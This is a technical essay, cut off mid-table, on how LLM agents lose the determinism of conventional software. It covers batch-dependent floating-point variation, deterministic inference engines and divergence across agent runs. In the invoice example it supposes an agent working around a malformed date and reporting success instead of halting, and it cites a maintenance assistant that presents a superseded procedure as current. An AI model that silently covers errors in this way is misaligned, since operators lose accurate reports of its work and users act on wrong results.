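# Losing determinism when software components become adaptive agents

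## What engineers relied on determinism for

Software is deterministic when the same inputs and the same starting state always give the same output. Engineers have relied on this property for decades, mostly without naming it. They are now replacing some of their older code with agents, which are programs in which a language model (a system that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time) repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. An agent may do the same task differently from one run to the next. It may also work around an error that would have halted the older code. Both changes affect how engineers find bugs, test their systems and vouch for them to outsiders.

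Suppose a company imports its suppliers' invoices every night. A script reads each supplier's file line by line and adds one row per invoice to the accounts database. It accepts dates only as year-month-day, so 4 March 2026 has to arrive as 2026-03-04. At 2 a.m. one night, a supplier that has just changed its billing software sends 04/03/2026 instead.

At the first such line, the script raises an exception, a signal that the current operation cannot finish, which passes control to whatever code handles it. Here, the handler removes the rows already inserted from that file, logs the line number and the offending text, alerts the engineer on duty and exits. This leaves the accounts as they were the evening before, whereas an agent in the script's place would probably continue processing the file.

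Real tools behave much like the script. PostgreSQL's *COPY* command can load a file into a table. According to its documentation, the load fails by default when it hits an error, and none of its rows become visible. An engineer who wants the load to continue despite unreadable values has to choose that beforehand. The command can then skip any row that contains such a value, or replace the value with an empty one. At the end it reports how many rows it skipped or changed, unless that message is turned off. Another option sets the maximum number of rows it may skip.

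### What the failed import was good for

When a deterministic import script fails on a file, engineers can reproduce the failure as often as they like. The engineer on duty copies the file to a laptop, runs the same version of the script and gets the same exception at the same line. After she fixes the date parser that caused it, one clean run on that file shows that this fault is gone.

The team then adds the file to the project's test suite, together with the result they now expect, and every later version of the script has to produce that result. Because an unchanged script always gives the same result for the same file, a test that suddenly fails means that somebody changed something.

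The caller, which is the code that started the script, benefits too. Here it is a scheduler that launches the night's jobs. Exceptions come in named types, so the scheduler's author can read the list and write a response to each before the jobs run. If the supplier's server did not answer, it makes sense to retry the operation. If the server stays unreachable, the scheduler can use a fallback, a second way of doing the job, such as fetching the file from a backup server. For an unreadable date, the author may decide to set that supplier's file aside and import the others.

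Auditors also rely on determinism. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2201* governs how auditors examine a public company's internal controls over financial reporting. For fully automated controls, such as a rule that rejects invoices with malformed dates, auditors may use a strategy called benchmarking. The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline. In later years, if the company's safeguards over program changes, access and computer operations still work, and the auditor verifies that the control has not changed, the auditor may conclude that it remains effective without repeating the earlier tests.

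The standard's stated reason is that automated controls generally do not break down through human failure. But inferring unchanged behaviour from unchanged code also requires determinism, which was a reasonable assumption for the programs the standard was written to cover. Even if the code stays the same, the auditor has to renew the baseline after a time. The standard warns that a control built for files with only positive amounts stops working once credits appear in them.

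### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

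In the invoice job, the failure is the absence of new invoices from that supplier, which the accounts department notices. The error is the date value that the script could not form. The fault is arguably the parser's narrow range of accepted date formats, although the company might prefer to blame the supplier, and the words "judged or supposed" allow for that disagreement. Faults can lie dormant. This one had been in the script since it was written and did no harm until an input activated it.

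The script's way of failing is fail-stop: it halts visibly at a detected error and does nothing further. The opposite is a silent failure, a wrong result delivered as if it were right, with no error raised. (Readers who go back to the older literature should beware. For Avižienis and colleagues, a "silent failure" is a system that delivers nothing at all, and a wrong result without a warning is an "unsignaled" failure.)

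Conventional software can also fail silently. Suppose the team had skipped its own date check and left the parsing to the database. PostgreSQL reads dates according to its DateStyle setting. If that is set to month-first, 04/03/2026 goes into the accounts as 3 April instead of 4 March, with no crash or alert. Any invoice dated on or before the twelfth of the month can be misread this way, and the load stops only if the file includes a date after the twelfth, such as 25/03/2026.

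### The parts of an agent

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents? (2026)*, a study of repeated agent behaviour, describes the standard agent loop. The model receives general instructions and the user's task. It replies with one or more calls to tools, which are functions, commands or services the agent can use. The tools run and return their results to the model, which then either calls more tools or gives a final answer. In the study, the loop ran for at most ten rounds.

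For the invoice job, the tools might read a file, query the database, insert rows and send a message to a colleague. The harness, rather than the model, executes these tool calls. It is the ordinary code around the model, and it also supplies the model's context and enforces limits such as the ten rounds. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, including all its model outputs and tool results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a run a "trial" and points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the harness together. A change in the agent's behaviour can therefore come from either.

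### Three levels of reproducibility

Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models, meaning descriptions of systems, and that it depends on how one defines the inputs and the behaviour. An agent's behaviour can usefully be defined in three ways, which give very different answers about whether it is deterministic.

The strictest standard of determinism requires runs to match bit for bit, including every token the model produces and every argument it passes to a tool. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems (2026)* uses such a measure, the share of runs whose complete record exactly matches the most common one. A single different token in the text of a plan breaks the match, even if every tool call is the same.

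A looser definition requires the same sequence of actions but allows the wording around them to vary. The loosest requires only the same outcome, meaning the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome, as Anthropic puts it, is whether the reservation exists in the database. High-performance computing already had terms for part of this distinction, which *Stochastic CHAOS (2026)* applies to language models. External determinism means identical final results, and internal determinism means identical step-by-step traces.

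An agent can repeat a decision much more consistently than the steps that lead to it. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gave agents synthetic data problems from a financial firm and asked them to repair each one, escalate it or quarantine the record. One agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, worked through 50 cases three times each. All three runs reached the same recorded decision in 84% of the cases, but they called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In 44% of the cases, the three runs did not all use the same set of tools, so the differences were not only in order.

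In one case, the record contained a negative trade price and all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one run also called the tool that escalates a problem to a human. Anyone who compared only the decisions would have found perfect agreement. Even that agreement is slightly uncertain, because the test software filled in "quarantine" whenever it could not read a decision from the agent's answer, and the test records do not show when it did so.

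On a separate task, an agent built on the open model GPT-OSS 20B showed the opposite mismatch. In three cases, it repeated its sequence of tool names but changed its decision. The names don't include the arguments or how the model interprets the results.

The percentage of cases in which an agent behaves consistently depends on the number of runs compared. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that returns one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that *k* independent runs all agree is 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*, which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight, even though the agent is the same. A claim that an agent "behaved consistently" therefore means little without the level of comparison and the number of runs.

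The level of determinism an organisation needs depends on the job. The accounts department needs the same outcome each time. A compliance officer may also need the same sequence of actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that varying sequences complicate an audit. An engineer who wants to step through a failure exactly as it happened needs the rerun to match the original bit for bit.

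### Determinism, predictability and correctness

Predictability is how well someone can say beforehand what a system will do. It is easy to run together with determinism, and both are easy to mistake for correctness, but each can occur without the other two:

- Deterministic only: a script with an arithmetic bug turns large invoices into the same absurd total every time, and nobody could have guessed the total in advance.
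- Predictable only: a broken service rejects every valid request, each time with a new random reference number.
- Correct only: an agent imports every invoice properly, by a different route each night that its owners could not have foretold.

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency separately from correctness. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores only 0.64.

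Their measure of predictability is narrower than the everyday idea. It compares the agent's stated confidence with its results to test whether the agent gives a usable warning that it is likely to fail. Engineers can also predict a system by reading its code, which is how the scheduler's author knew what the import script would do with a bad date. But she cannot predict what a model will do by reading the harness around it.

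### Ordinary software was never fully deterministic

Conventional programs did not always repeat themselves either, so it would be wrong to contrast agents with a fully deterministic past. *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, a blog post by Haldar that argues against this contrast, lists several sources of variation in conventional systems. The external libraries that programs use change. Memory management runs at different moments, caches hold different things, and some runtimes select which code to optimise while the program is running.

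The classic source of nondeterminism is the timing of threads, parts of a program that run side by side. Suppose two threads of the import script each add an invoice to a running total. Both read 1,000. One adds 50 and writes 1,050, then the other adds 70 and writes 1,070, so the total omits the first invoice. On most nights one thread finishes before the other starts, and the total is right. In Lee's terms, counting the exact schedule of the threads as an input would restore determinism, but hardly anyone records that schedule.

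Distributed systems, whose parts run on separate machines, are also less predictable because the network can lose messages. If a payment request gets no reply, the sender cannot tell whether the request or the reply was lost, so a retry may pay the supplier twice. Engineers number the messages so that the receiver can recognise a duplicate.

The best-known account of such bugs is Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), a study of failures at Tandem Computers, which made machines for customers who needed their systems to stay running. Gray divided software bugs into Bohrbugs, which are solid like Bohr's model of the atom and appear every time, and Heisenbugs, which disappear when someone tries to look at them. He conjectured that most bugs left in mature software are Heisenbugs, because testing and early use remove the bugs that cause a failure every time. The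 remaining bugs depend on rare conditions, such as a temporary device fault, full storage or an unlucky order of threads. An operation that fails this way will probably succeed if it is restarted from a clean state, because the conditions around it will have changed slightly.

His one measurement came from Tandem's spooler, a system program. Its processes stopped as soon as they detected a fault, and a twin process then retried the operation. In the error logs of several dozen systems, only one of 132 software faults recurred on the retry. The sample covers one component of one company's well-tested product, so the ratio may not hold for software in general.

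Variation even helped Tandem's customers, because retrying works only if something is different the second time. Gray notes that two processes executing the same instructions in lockstep give no protection against Heisenbugs, since both hit the bug and fail in the same way.

Engineers have long built dependable systems from parts that vary. Haldar concludes that language models call for the same treatment, with clear specifications, tests and feedback loops around them. This seems right as far as the variation itself goes, but Gray's design also relied on a fixed response to failure. Engineers couldn't predict when a Heisenbug would occur, but they knew that the process would stop, the database would undo the unfinished transaction (a group of operations that take effect together or not at all), and the twin would start again from a known state. They could write this response down, test it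 by killing a process on purpose, and rely on it.

With an agent, the model also chooses how to respond to the error during the run. The scheduler's author can no longer write a branch for each listed exception, because the agent may handle the bad date in its own way and report success. Its next step also starts from the state its earlier actions left, unless the harness undoes them. Checking the result can make up for some of this, but Haldar acknowledges that programming is an especially easy case, since one can run the generated code and see whether it works. The invoice file offers no such check, because 4 March and 3 April are both valid dates and nothing in the imported row shows which one the supplier meant.

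## Why the same prompt can produce different output

An agent that reads the date 04/03/2026 in the invoice file has to choose a month, and it may choose March one night and April the next. The model first computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The inference engine, the software that runs the model on a server, then uses the scores to pick one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The pick is often random by design. The scores can also differ slightly between two requests with identical prompts, even after an engineer has turned off random selection.

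### From scores to a token

The engine converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If token i has the logit zᵢ and the temperature is T, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens have a realistic chance of coming next in the agent's text: "March" with a logit of 3, "April" with 2 and "unclear" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1. They add up to 28.5, so "March" gets 20.1/28.5, or about 70.5%. At a temperature of 0.5, every logit doubles before the exponential. The three values become 403.4, 54.6 and 1, and "March" rises to 87.9%.

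| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 3 | 70.5% | 87.9% |
| April | 2 | 25.9% | 11.9% |
| unclear | 0 | 3.5% | 0.2% |

To pick a token, the engine can lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draw a random number. At temperature 1, "March" covers the line up to 0.705 and "April" covers the stretch from there to 0.965, so a draw of 0.8 gives "April". At temperature 0.5, "March" extends to 0.879, and the same draw gives "March".

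At temperature T, the odds of "March" against "April" are exp(1/T) to 1, or 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1 and about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 0.1. The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so engines skip the random draw and take the token with the highest logit, which engineers call greedy decoding. If tokens tie exactly, SGLang, a widely used open-source engine, takes the first of them, according to *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). In theory, then, a model at temperature 0 is deterministic.

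A seed is meant to make the output repeatable at higher temperatures. It is the starting value for the formula a computer uses to produce "random" numbers, so the same seed always gives the same series of draws. The seed doesn't affect the probabilities, so a small shift in them can still change the output. If the border between the ranges for "March" and "April" moves from 0.7054 to 0.7052, a draw of 0.7053 selects a different month.

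On a shared server, another customer's request may also use up the random number that a given request would have received. Gond and colleagues explain that SGLang's deterministic sampler avoids this by deriving each request's random numbers from that request's own seed.

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature zero because the logits themselves vary, as a result of how computers add fractions. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and the machine rounds off the rest after every operation. The order of addition can therefore change the total, even when the machine rounds every step correctly. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds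 the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

With more numbers, there are more possible totals. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a program that adds eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The numbers are four values and their negatives, so the correct total is zero, but the program gets 102 different totals, all close to zero.

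That program used high-precision numbers, but language models often run in BF16, a much less precise 16-bit format. BF16 stores 7 bits after the leading digit, while the standard 32-bit format stores 23. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that BF16 stores 1.00012 as 1.

Rounding can make the output vary only if the machine adds the numbers in a different order from one run to the next. If the order never changed, the machine would make the same rounding errors every time, and the text would be slightly inexact but repeatable.

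### How other people's requests change the text

An inference server usually collects the requests that have arrived and processes them as a batch, because this makes much better use of the hardware. The invoice agent's request might share a batch with two others at 2 a.m. and with fifty at noon.

For each operation, the server's graphics processor (GPU) runs a small program called a kernel. The kernels that matter most here do matrix multiplication, where every output number is a sum of thousands of products. A large batch has enough of these sums to keep all the GPU's cores busy, so each core can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so many kernels split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and add the partial totals at the end. This is faster, but it groups the numbers differently, as in the example with 1,000, 4 and 4, and the last bits of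 the result may change.

These small differences pass through all the layers of the model and reach the logits. They usually do no harm. In the example, "March" scored a whole point higher than "April", and rounding errors of this kind would hardly close that gap. But they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues report a case in which the same model answered the same question on two server set-ups. On one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model chose a different word and continued its answer from there.

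Gond and colleagues measured how much of a model's output stays the same when a request is repeated under different server load. They ran the same 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, first one at a time and then on a server receiving six requests a second. The two outputs usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs had almost no tokens in common at the same positions.

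In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, which is typical of a near-tie. The other differences appeared later in the answers.

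### Why racing threads are not the cause

Many engineers had attributed this variation to thread timing. A GPU's cores work at the same time, so if each one added its part to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would depend on which cores finished first, as with the two threads that updated a running total in the import script. Yuan and colleagues give the same explanation in a passage that Thinking Machines Lab quotes and corrects.

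Kernels that work this way exist, but text generation rarely requires them. Library authors have found ways to combine the cores' results in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed. As a check, He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, with all its cores running, and got the same bits every time.

The server is deterministic in a strict sense, because the same set of requests, batched in the same way, gives the same outputs. A customer sees variation because other customers' requests are effectively an input to her result, and she can neither see nor repeat them. This illustrates Lee's point that determinism depends on how one defines the inputs. To remove the variation, engineers need an order of addition that stays the same when the batch changes; they don't have to control the timing of thousands of threads. Moving to other hardware won't help, since servers that use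 ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips also batch their requests.

### How much the answers vary

Yuan and colleagues tested models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. The results varied most for a small reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Its score on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups in BF16, and none in 32-bit arithmetic. Each answer in that set is worth 3.3 points, so a deviation of 9 points amounts to only about three answers. On a larger set, outputs diverged for more than 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit.

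Their experiment changed hardware and batch size together, whereas *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed only the load on the server. It tested the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school-level word problems at three levels of load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, while overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. These changes hardly matter to a team that cares about average quality, but they matter a good deal to someone who has to explain why a particular invoice came out differently, or to an engineer whose test compares outputs character by character.

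The simplest precaution is to compute in 32 bits throughout, but that roughly doubles both memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each multiplication. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of problems diverged. Higher precision makes the rounding differences smaller, so they change the outcome of a near-tie less often. But the order of addition still changes with the batch, so identical output isn't guaranteed.

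### Keeping the order fixed

Thinking Machines Lab kept the order of addition constant by rewriting the kernels for the three operations in which a model adds up long rows of numbers: matrix multiplication, a rescaling step called normalisation, and attention, in which each token draws on the tokens before it. The new kernels are batch-invariant, meaning that a request gets bit-identical results whichever other requests the server processes with it.

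For matrix multiplication, he used one fixed configuration for every batch size. Attention was harder because, with a long text, the kernel has to split the work among cores or become very slow. Standard kernels choose the number of pieces to suit the batch, so he fixed the size of each piece instead. A text of 1,000 tokens then always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

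With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. Deterministic generation was slower in a separate test with a smaller model, which normally produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42.

The two leading open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, soon built deterministic modes on this idea. Three systems from 2026 were designed to improve on these modes, and each keeps something different fixed.

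In LLM-42, Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, even when only a few need deterministic output. In their test, SGLang produced 931 tokens a second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and speed fell to about 415 tokens a second.

LLM-42 generates tokens the fast way and checks them afterwards. Once it has, say, 32 new tokens, the same model processes them again in a single pass of constant size, padded with dummy tokens if necessary. In most kernels, the order of addition depends on the size of the input, so a constant size gives a constant order. Tokens that match the check go to the user. At the first mismatch, the engine keeps the checking pass's token, discards everything after it and resumes from there. It also replaces the intermediate results stored during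 fast generation, because their rounding errors depend on the batch and could change a later token.

LLM-42's checking step is practical because a model can check many tokens at once, although it has to generate them one by one. When one of 11 requests had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. When every request had to be, it recomputed at most 11% of the tokens. Customers use a flag to choose determinism for each request.

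Batch size is not the only thing that changes on a busy server. The engine may read a long prompt all at once or in chunks. It may reuse stored results if an earlier request began with the same text. It may also process a given token as part of the prompt in one run and as newly generated text in another. Agents encounter these variations constantly because each round of the agent loop sends back the conversation so far, including text the model has just generated.

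*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, September 2026) defines determinism in a way that covers these cases. The definition compares two executions with the same model, hardware and software configuration, prompt and starting state of the random sampler. The engine is deterministic if both executions have bit-identical logits and the same token at every output position that both reach. If one has produced 50 tokens and the other 80, the first 50 must match.

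A later test of the existing deterministic modes compared logits bit for bit on two small open models. The table gives the number of matching comparisons for Gemma3-4B. FA3 and Triton are alternative attention kernels.

| Engine and mode | Different batches (of 296) | Prompt read in chunks (of 90) | Generated text re-read as prompt (of 384) | Stored results reused (of 14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
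| vLLM, normal | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, normal | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

On the other model, Llama3.1-8B, both versions of vLLM's mode and the FA3 version of SGLang's mode matched every time. SGLang's Triton version passed the tests with different batches and chunks, but matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons where the engine reprocessed generated text as a prompt.

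One cause of the Gemma mismatches is how the FA3 kernel handles the model's layers that look back only over a limited window of text. The kernel uses a length limit for the whole batch to determine whether it needs to apply the window, so a long prompt can change the calculation for a short one in the same batch. A mismatch in the logits doesn't always change a token, and Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug. Still, an engineer who turns on a "deterministic" mode would probably expect a stronger guarantee.

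Vosti chooses its kernels at startup and keeps them regardless of later traffic. It reuses stored results only after checking that they belong to exactly the same preceding tokens. The team backed this with about 65,000 lines of machine-checked proofs for an engine of 14,000 lines. Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It runs only on a single GPU. In a simulated agent workload, it finished sooner than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but later than SGLang's deterministic mode, and both engines were faster still in their normal modes.

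**Detent**, from November 2026, is the newest and fastest of the three. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once their settings are fixed. The variation arises because the engine selects a kernel and its settings based on the batch. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang avoid this by allowing only one conservative kernel per operation.

Detent keeps the fast kernels but prevents the batch from influencing which one is selected. Engineers write the selection rules in a small language that a solver can analyse. The solver traces every path by which the batch could influence the choice and finds the fewest values it must replace with constants to block them all. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, the rules involve 8,076 values, and replacing three of them is enough. A tuner then tries the permitted constants on a sample of the expected traffic and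 keeps the fastest set. If a request breaks the conditions under which the constants are valid, the engine stops with an error instead of trying another kernel, so Detent is fail-stop, like the import script.

On two models running on four GPUs, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the same engine in normal mode. The existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The largest gaps came from overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the engine could answer them. When each engine ran within its own capacity, vLLM's deterministic mode on one workload and SGLang's on another still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

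In live serving, Detent had lower latency with every request deterministic than LLM-42 had with only 2% of requests deterministic. LLM-42 did slightly better when processing long documents offline, if few of them needed determinism.

Detent's speed depends on how closely traffic resembles the sample used to tune its constants. In one test, processing long documents with constants tuned for short chats took 4.17 times as long as with the right constants. Retuning the server can also change the text produced for old requests, as a software update can, because new constants may change the order in which numbers are added.

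Whether a deterministic mode prevents batch-dependence evidently depends on the model. Xin and colleagues found no batch-dependence in vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes on their two main models, in contrast to the other team's results for Gemma3-4B. It can also depend on the settings of other requests in the batch. When Xin's team ran SGLang's deterministic mode with random sampling and fixed seeds, the output changed in all 20 tests in which one other request used a different sampling method.

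### What a customer of a hosted model can set

Most companies don't run these engines themselves. They send requests to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and can change only the settings the provider exposes. The newest models have fewer of these settings than earlier ones did.

OpenAI introduced a seed parameter in 2023. The company said in its guide that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and server configuration were the same. Customers could identify the configuration by a code called the system fingerprint, which might change a few times a year. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its own cloud, warned that some variation was "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint matched.

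OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current reference for that interface, marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, so developers should no longer build on them. It still describes a temperature setting from 0 to 2, but not every model accepts one. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, and reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. These two models can use tools only through OpenAI's newer Responses interface. According to *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, that interface has no seed setting. If that is still true, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra runs with neither a temperature setting nor a seed.

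Anthropic's models have changed in the same way. An older Anthropic reference allowed temperatures from 0 to 1 and noted that even 0 would not be fully deterministic. The temperature for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, must be 1.0 or left unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, which lists no seed among the sampling settings. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than 1.0, according to LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests to different providers.

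Google's Gemini interface still has more of the old controls. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, lists Gemini's temperature range as 0 to 2, with a default of 1. The interface also accepts a seed, but at least one developer has reported getting two different answers to the same request with the same seed.

Customers can also choose a model version, but this guarantees them less than a fixed version of ordinary software would. In mid-2025, OpenAI told customers to expect different behaviour from one snapshot, or frozen version, to the next. It used to put dates in snapshot names, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, but its *GPT-6 Astra* page now gives "gpt-6-astra" as the name of both the model and its default snapshot, so the name has no date to tell versions apart. Versions also expire, whereas the company in the invoice example could keep its old script for decades.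 AWS promises on its *GPT-6 Astra* page that the model will stay available on its cloud until at least September 2027, one year after its release.

Even with a fixed model version, temperature zero and a seed, a customer would still lack the control she needs most, over the batch, the kernels and the type of GPU. The provider decides all of these and usually has good commercial reasons to let them vary. A provider could in principle sell exact repetition as an option, since LLM-42's flag can be set for each request and Detent adds little overhead. Until one does, a customer who may need to show what the model produced has to store the output when it arrives. The section on debugging covers what engineers can do with such records.

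### Exact repetition on one's own servers

A company that needs bit-identical output can run an open model itself, in a deterministic mode that it has tested with that model. It also has to keep the same hardware. Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same result on different generations of GPU, because the chips' matrix units round intermediate results in different ways that aren't officially documented.

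Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, avoid this problem for matrix multiplication. Their kernels bypass the special matrix units and use only basic instructions, whose results are specified to the bit by a published standard. The order of addition depends only on the dimensions of the matrices. In all seven test cases, the results were identical on three generations of Nvidia chips, while LayerCast's never matched across all three. Attention and a few smaller operations still run on other code, so the guarantee doesn't yet extend to the whole model.

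The same team found a much simpler source of variation. The standard template for Llama-3.2, one of the models they tested, inserts the current date into every prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the model received different text before and after. In one comparison, this made 37.6% of the prompts appear to give different results on different GPUs. Those prompts would not have diverged if the date had been held constant.

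## How small differences grow during an agent run

The date in Llama's template changed the prompt once, at midnight, but an agent's prompt changes at every step because the harness adds the model's latest output and the tool results before calling the model again. A difference that would alter one phrase in a chatbot's answer can therefore alter which tool an agent calls, what the tool returns and what the agent does next.

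### Each step becomes input to the next

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write a run of K steps as one long sequence:

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

C₁ is the opening text, which contains the general instructions and the user's task. G₁ is what the model generates in the first step, including any reasoning and tool calls, and R₁ is what the tools return. The symbol ⊕ joins one piece to the next. The model generates each G from everything to its left, so a changed token in G₁ becomes part of the input to every later step. If that token is in a tool call, it can also change R₁.

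Suppose the invoice agent opens the file with the strange dates. In one run it writes "check the other rows" and finds only dates that could also be read either way. In another it writes "check earlier invoices", queries the database, and finds that this supplier has billed on the fourth of every month for years. The first run may settle on 3 April and the second on 4 March, although both began with the same file and instructions.

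Bjarnason and colleagues report two runs that split in this way. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-32B and run at temperature zero, had to let programmers loop directly over the pages of Paginator, a class in the web framework Django that divides long lists into pages. Both runs produced the same first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched inside a single file whose location it had assumed. It found the right file but inserted its new code in a place that broke the program's syntax. The second run searched a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

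This pair of runs shows how quickly a harmless difference in phrasing can become a difference in what the agent looks at. It doesn't prove that the choice between "search" and "check" decided the outcome, since the runs also differed in many later tokens. Testing that would require many runs restarted from each wording.

Under a simple model, longer runs are more likely to diverge. If each step has a 2% chance of introducing a difference that matters, 82% of 10-step runs avoid one, but only 13% of 100-step runs do. The model assumes that runs never recover from such a difference, but agents often do. A failing test can lead a programming agent back to the line it got wrong, and two different series of database queries can end with the same row. In Khatchadourian's test with financial records, repeated runs agreed on the decision far more often than on the tool calls that led to it. Bjarnason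 and colleagues expect variation to increase with the length of a run, but they did not test this.

### What changes outside the model

The replies R₁, R₂ and so on come from the world, which may differ between two runs even if the model does not:

- Clocks give every run a different time, and a slow server can push a run past a time limit.
- Networks lose messages, and services refuse requests from a customer who has sent too many. The harness may then retry, which changes the timing of everything that follows.
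- Search engines reorder their results, and the documents behind them change.
- Other people and programs edit the data an agent reads. A developer may also rename a tool's parameters.
- Other agents may be working on the same records. In some tests a language model also plays the customer, and its replies can vary too.
- Notes that an agent saved in an earlier run can steer a later one, so the second run differs because the first one happened.

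A change of this kind can cause harm without any component breaking. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

Adding a second agent as a checker helps less than one might hope. If two agents each missed 10% of errors independently, both would miss only 1%. But Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates can underestimate how many errors both miss.

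Bit-exact inference removes none of these sources. A batch-invariant engine guarantees identical tokens only for identical prompts. If the agent's clock tool returns 02:00:13 one night and 02:00:14 the next, the engine correctly computes different logits, and the agent may take a different action.

A deterministic engine removes differences that begin inside the engine. The two Django runs diverged before either had called a tool, so the environment can't have caused the difference. In a sealed test environment, where every tool returns the same result for the same call, a deterministic engine could make whole runs repeat. An agent that searches the live web or shares a database with other users doesn't run in such an environment.

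### The same 500 tasks, ten times over

The Django task belongs to SWE-Bench-Verified, a widely used set of 500 problems that users reported in software projects on GitHub. The agent must change the project's code, and automated tests check whether the change solves the problem. Most published scores come from one run per task.

Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the whole set ten times in each of 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperatures, zero and the one recommended for the model. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B trained further to work as a programming agent, and Devstral-2 is a larger model from Mistral. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten repetitions.

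| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
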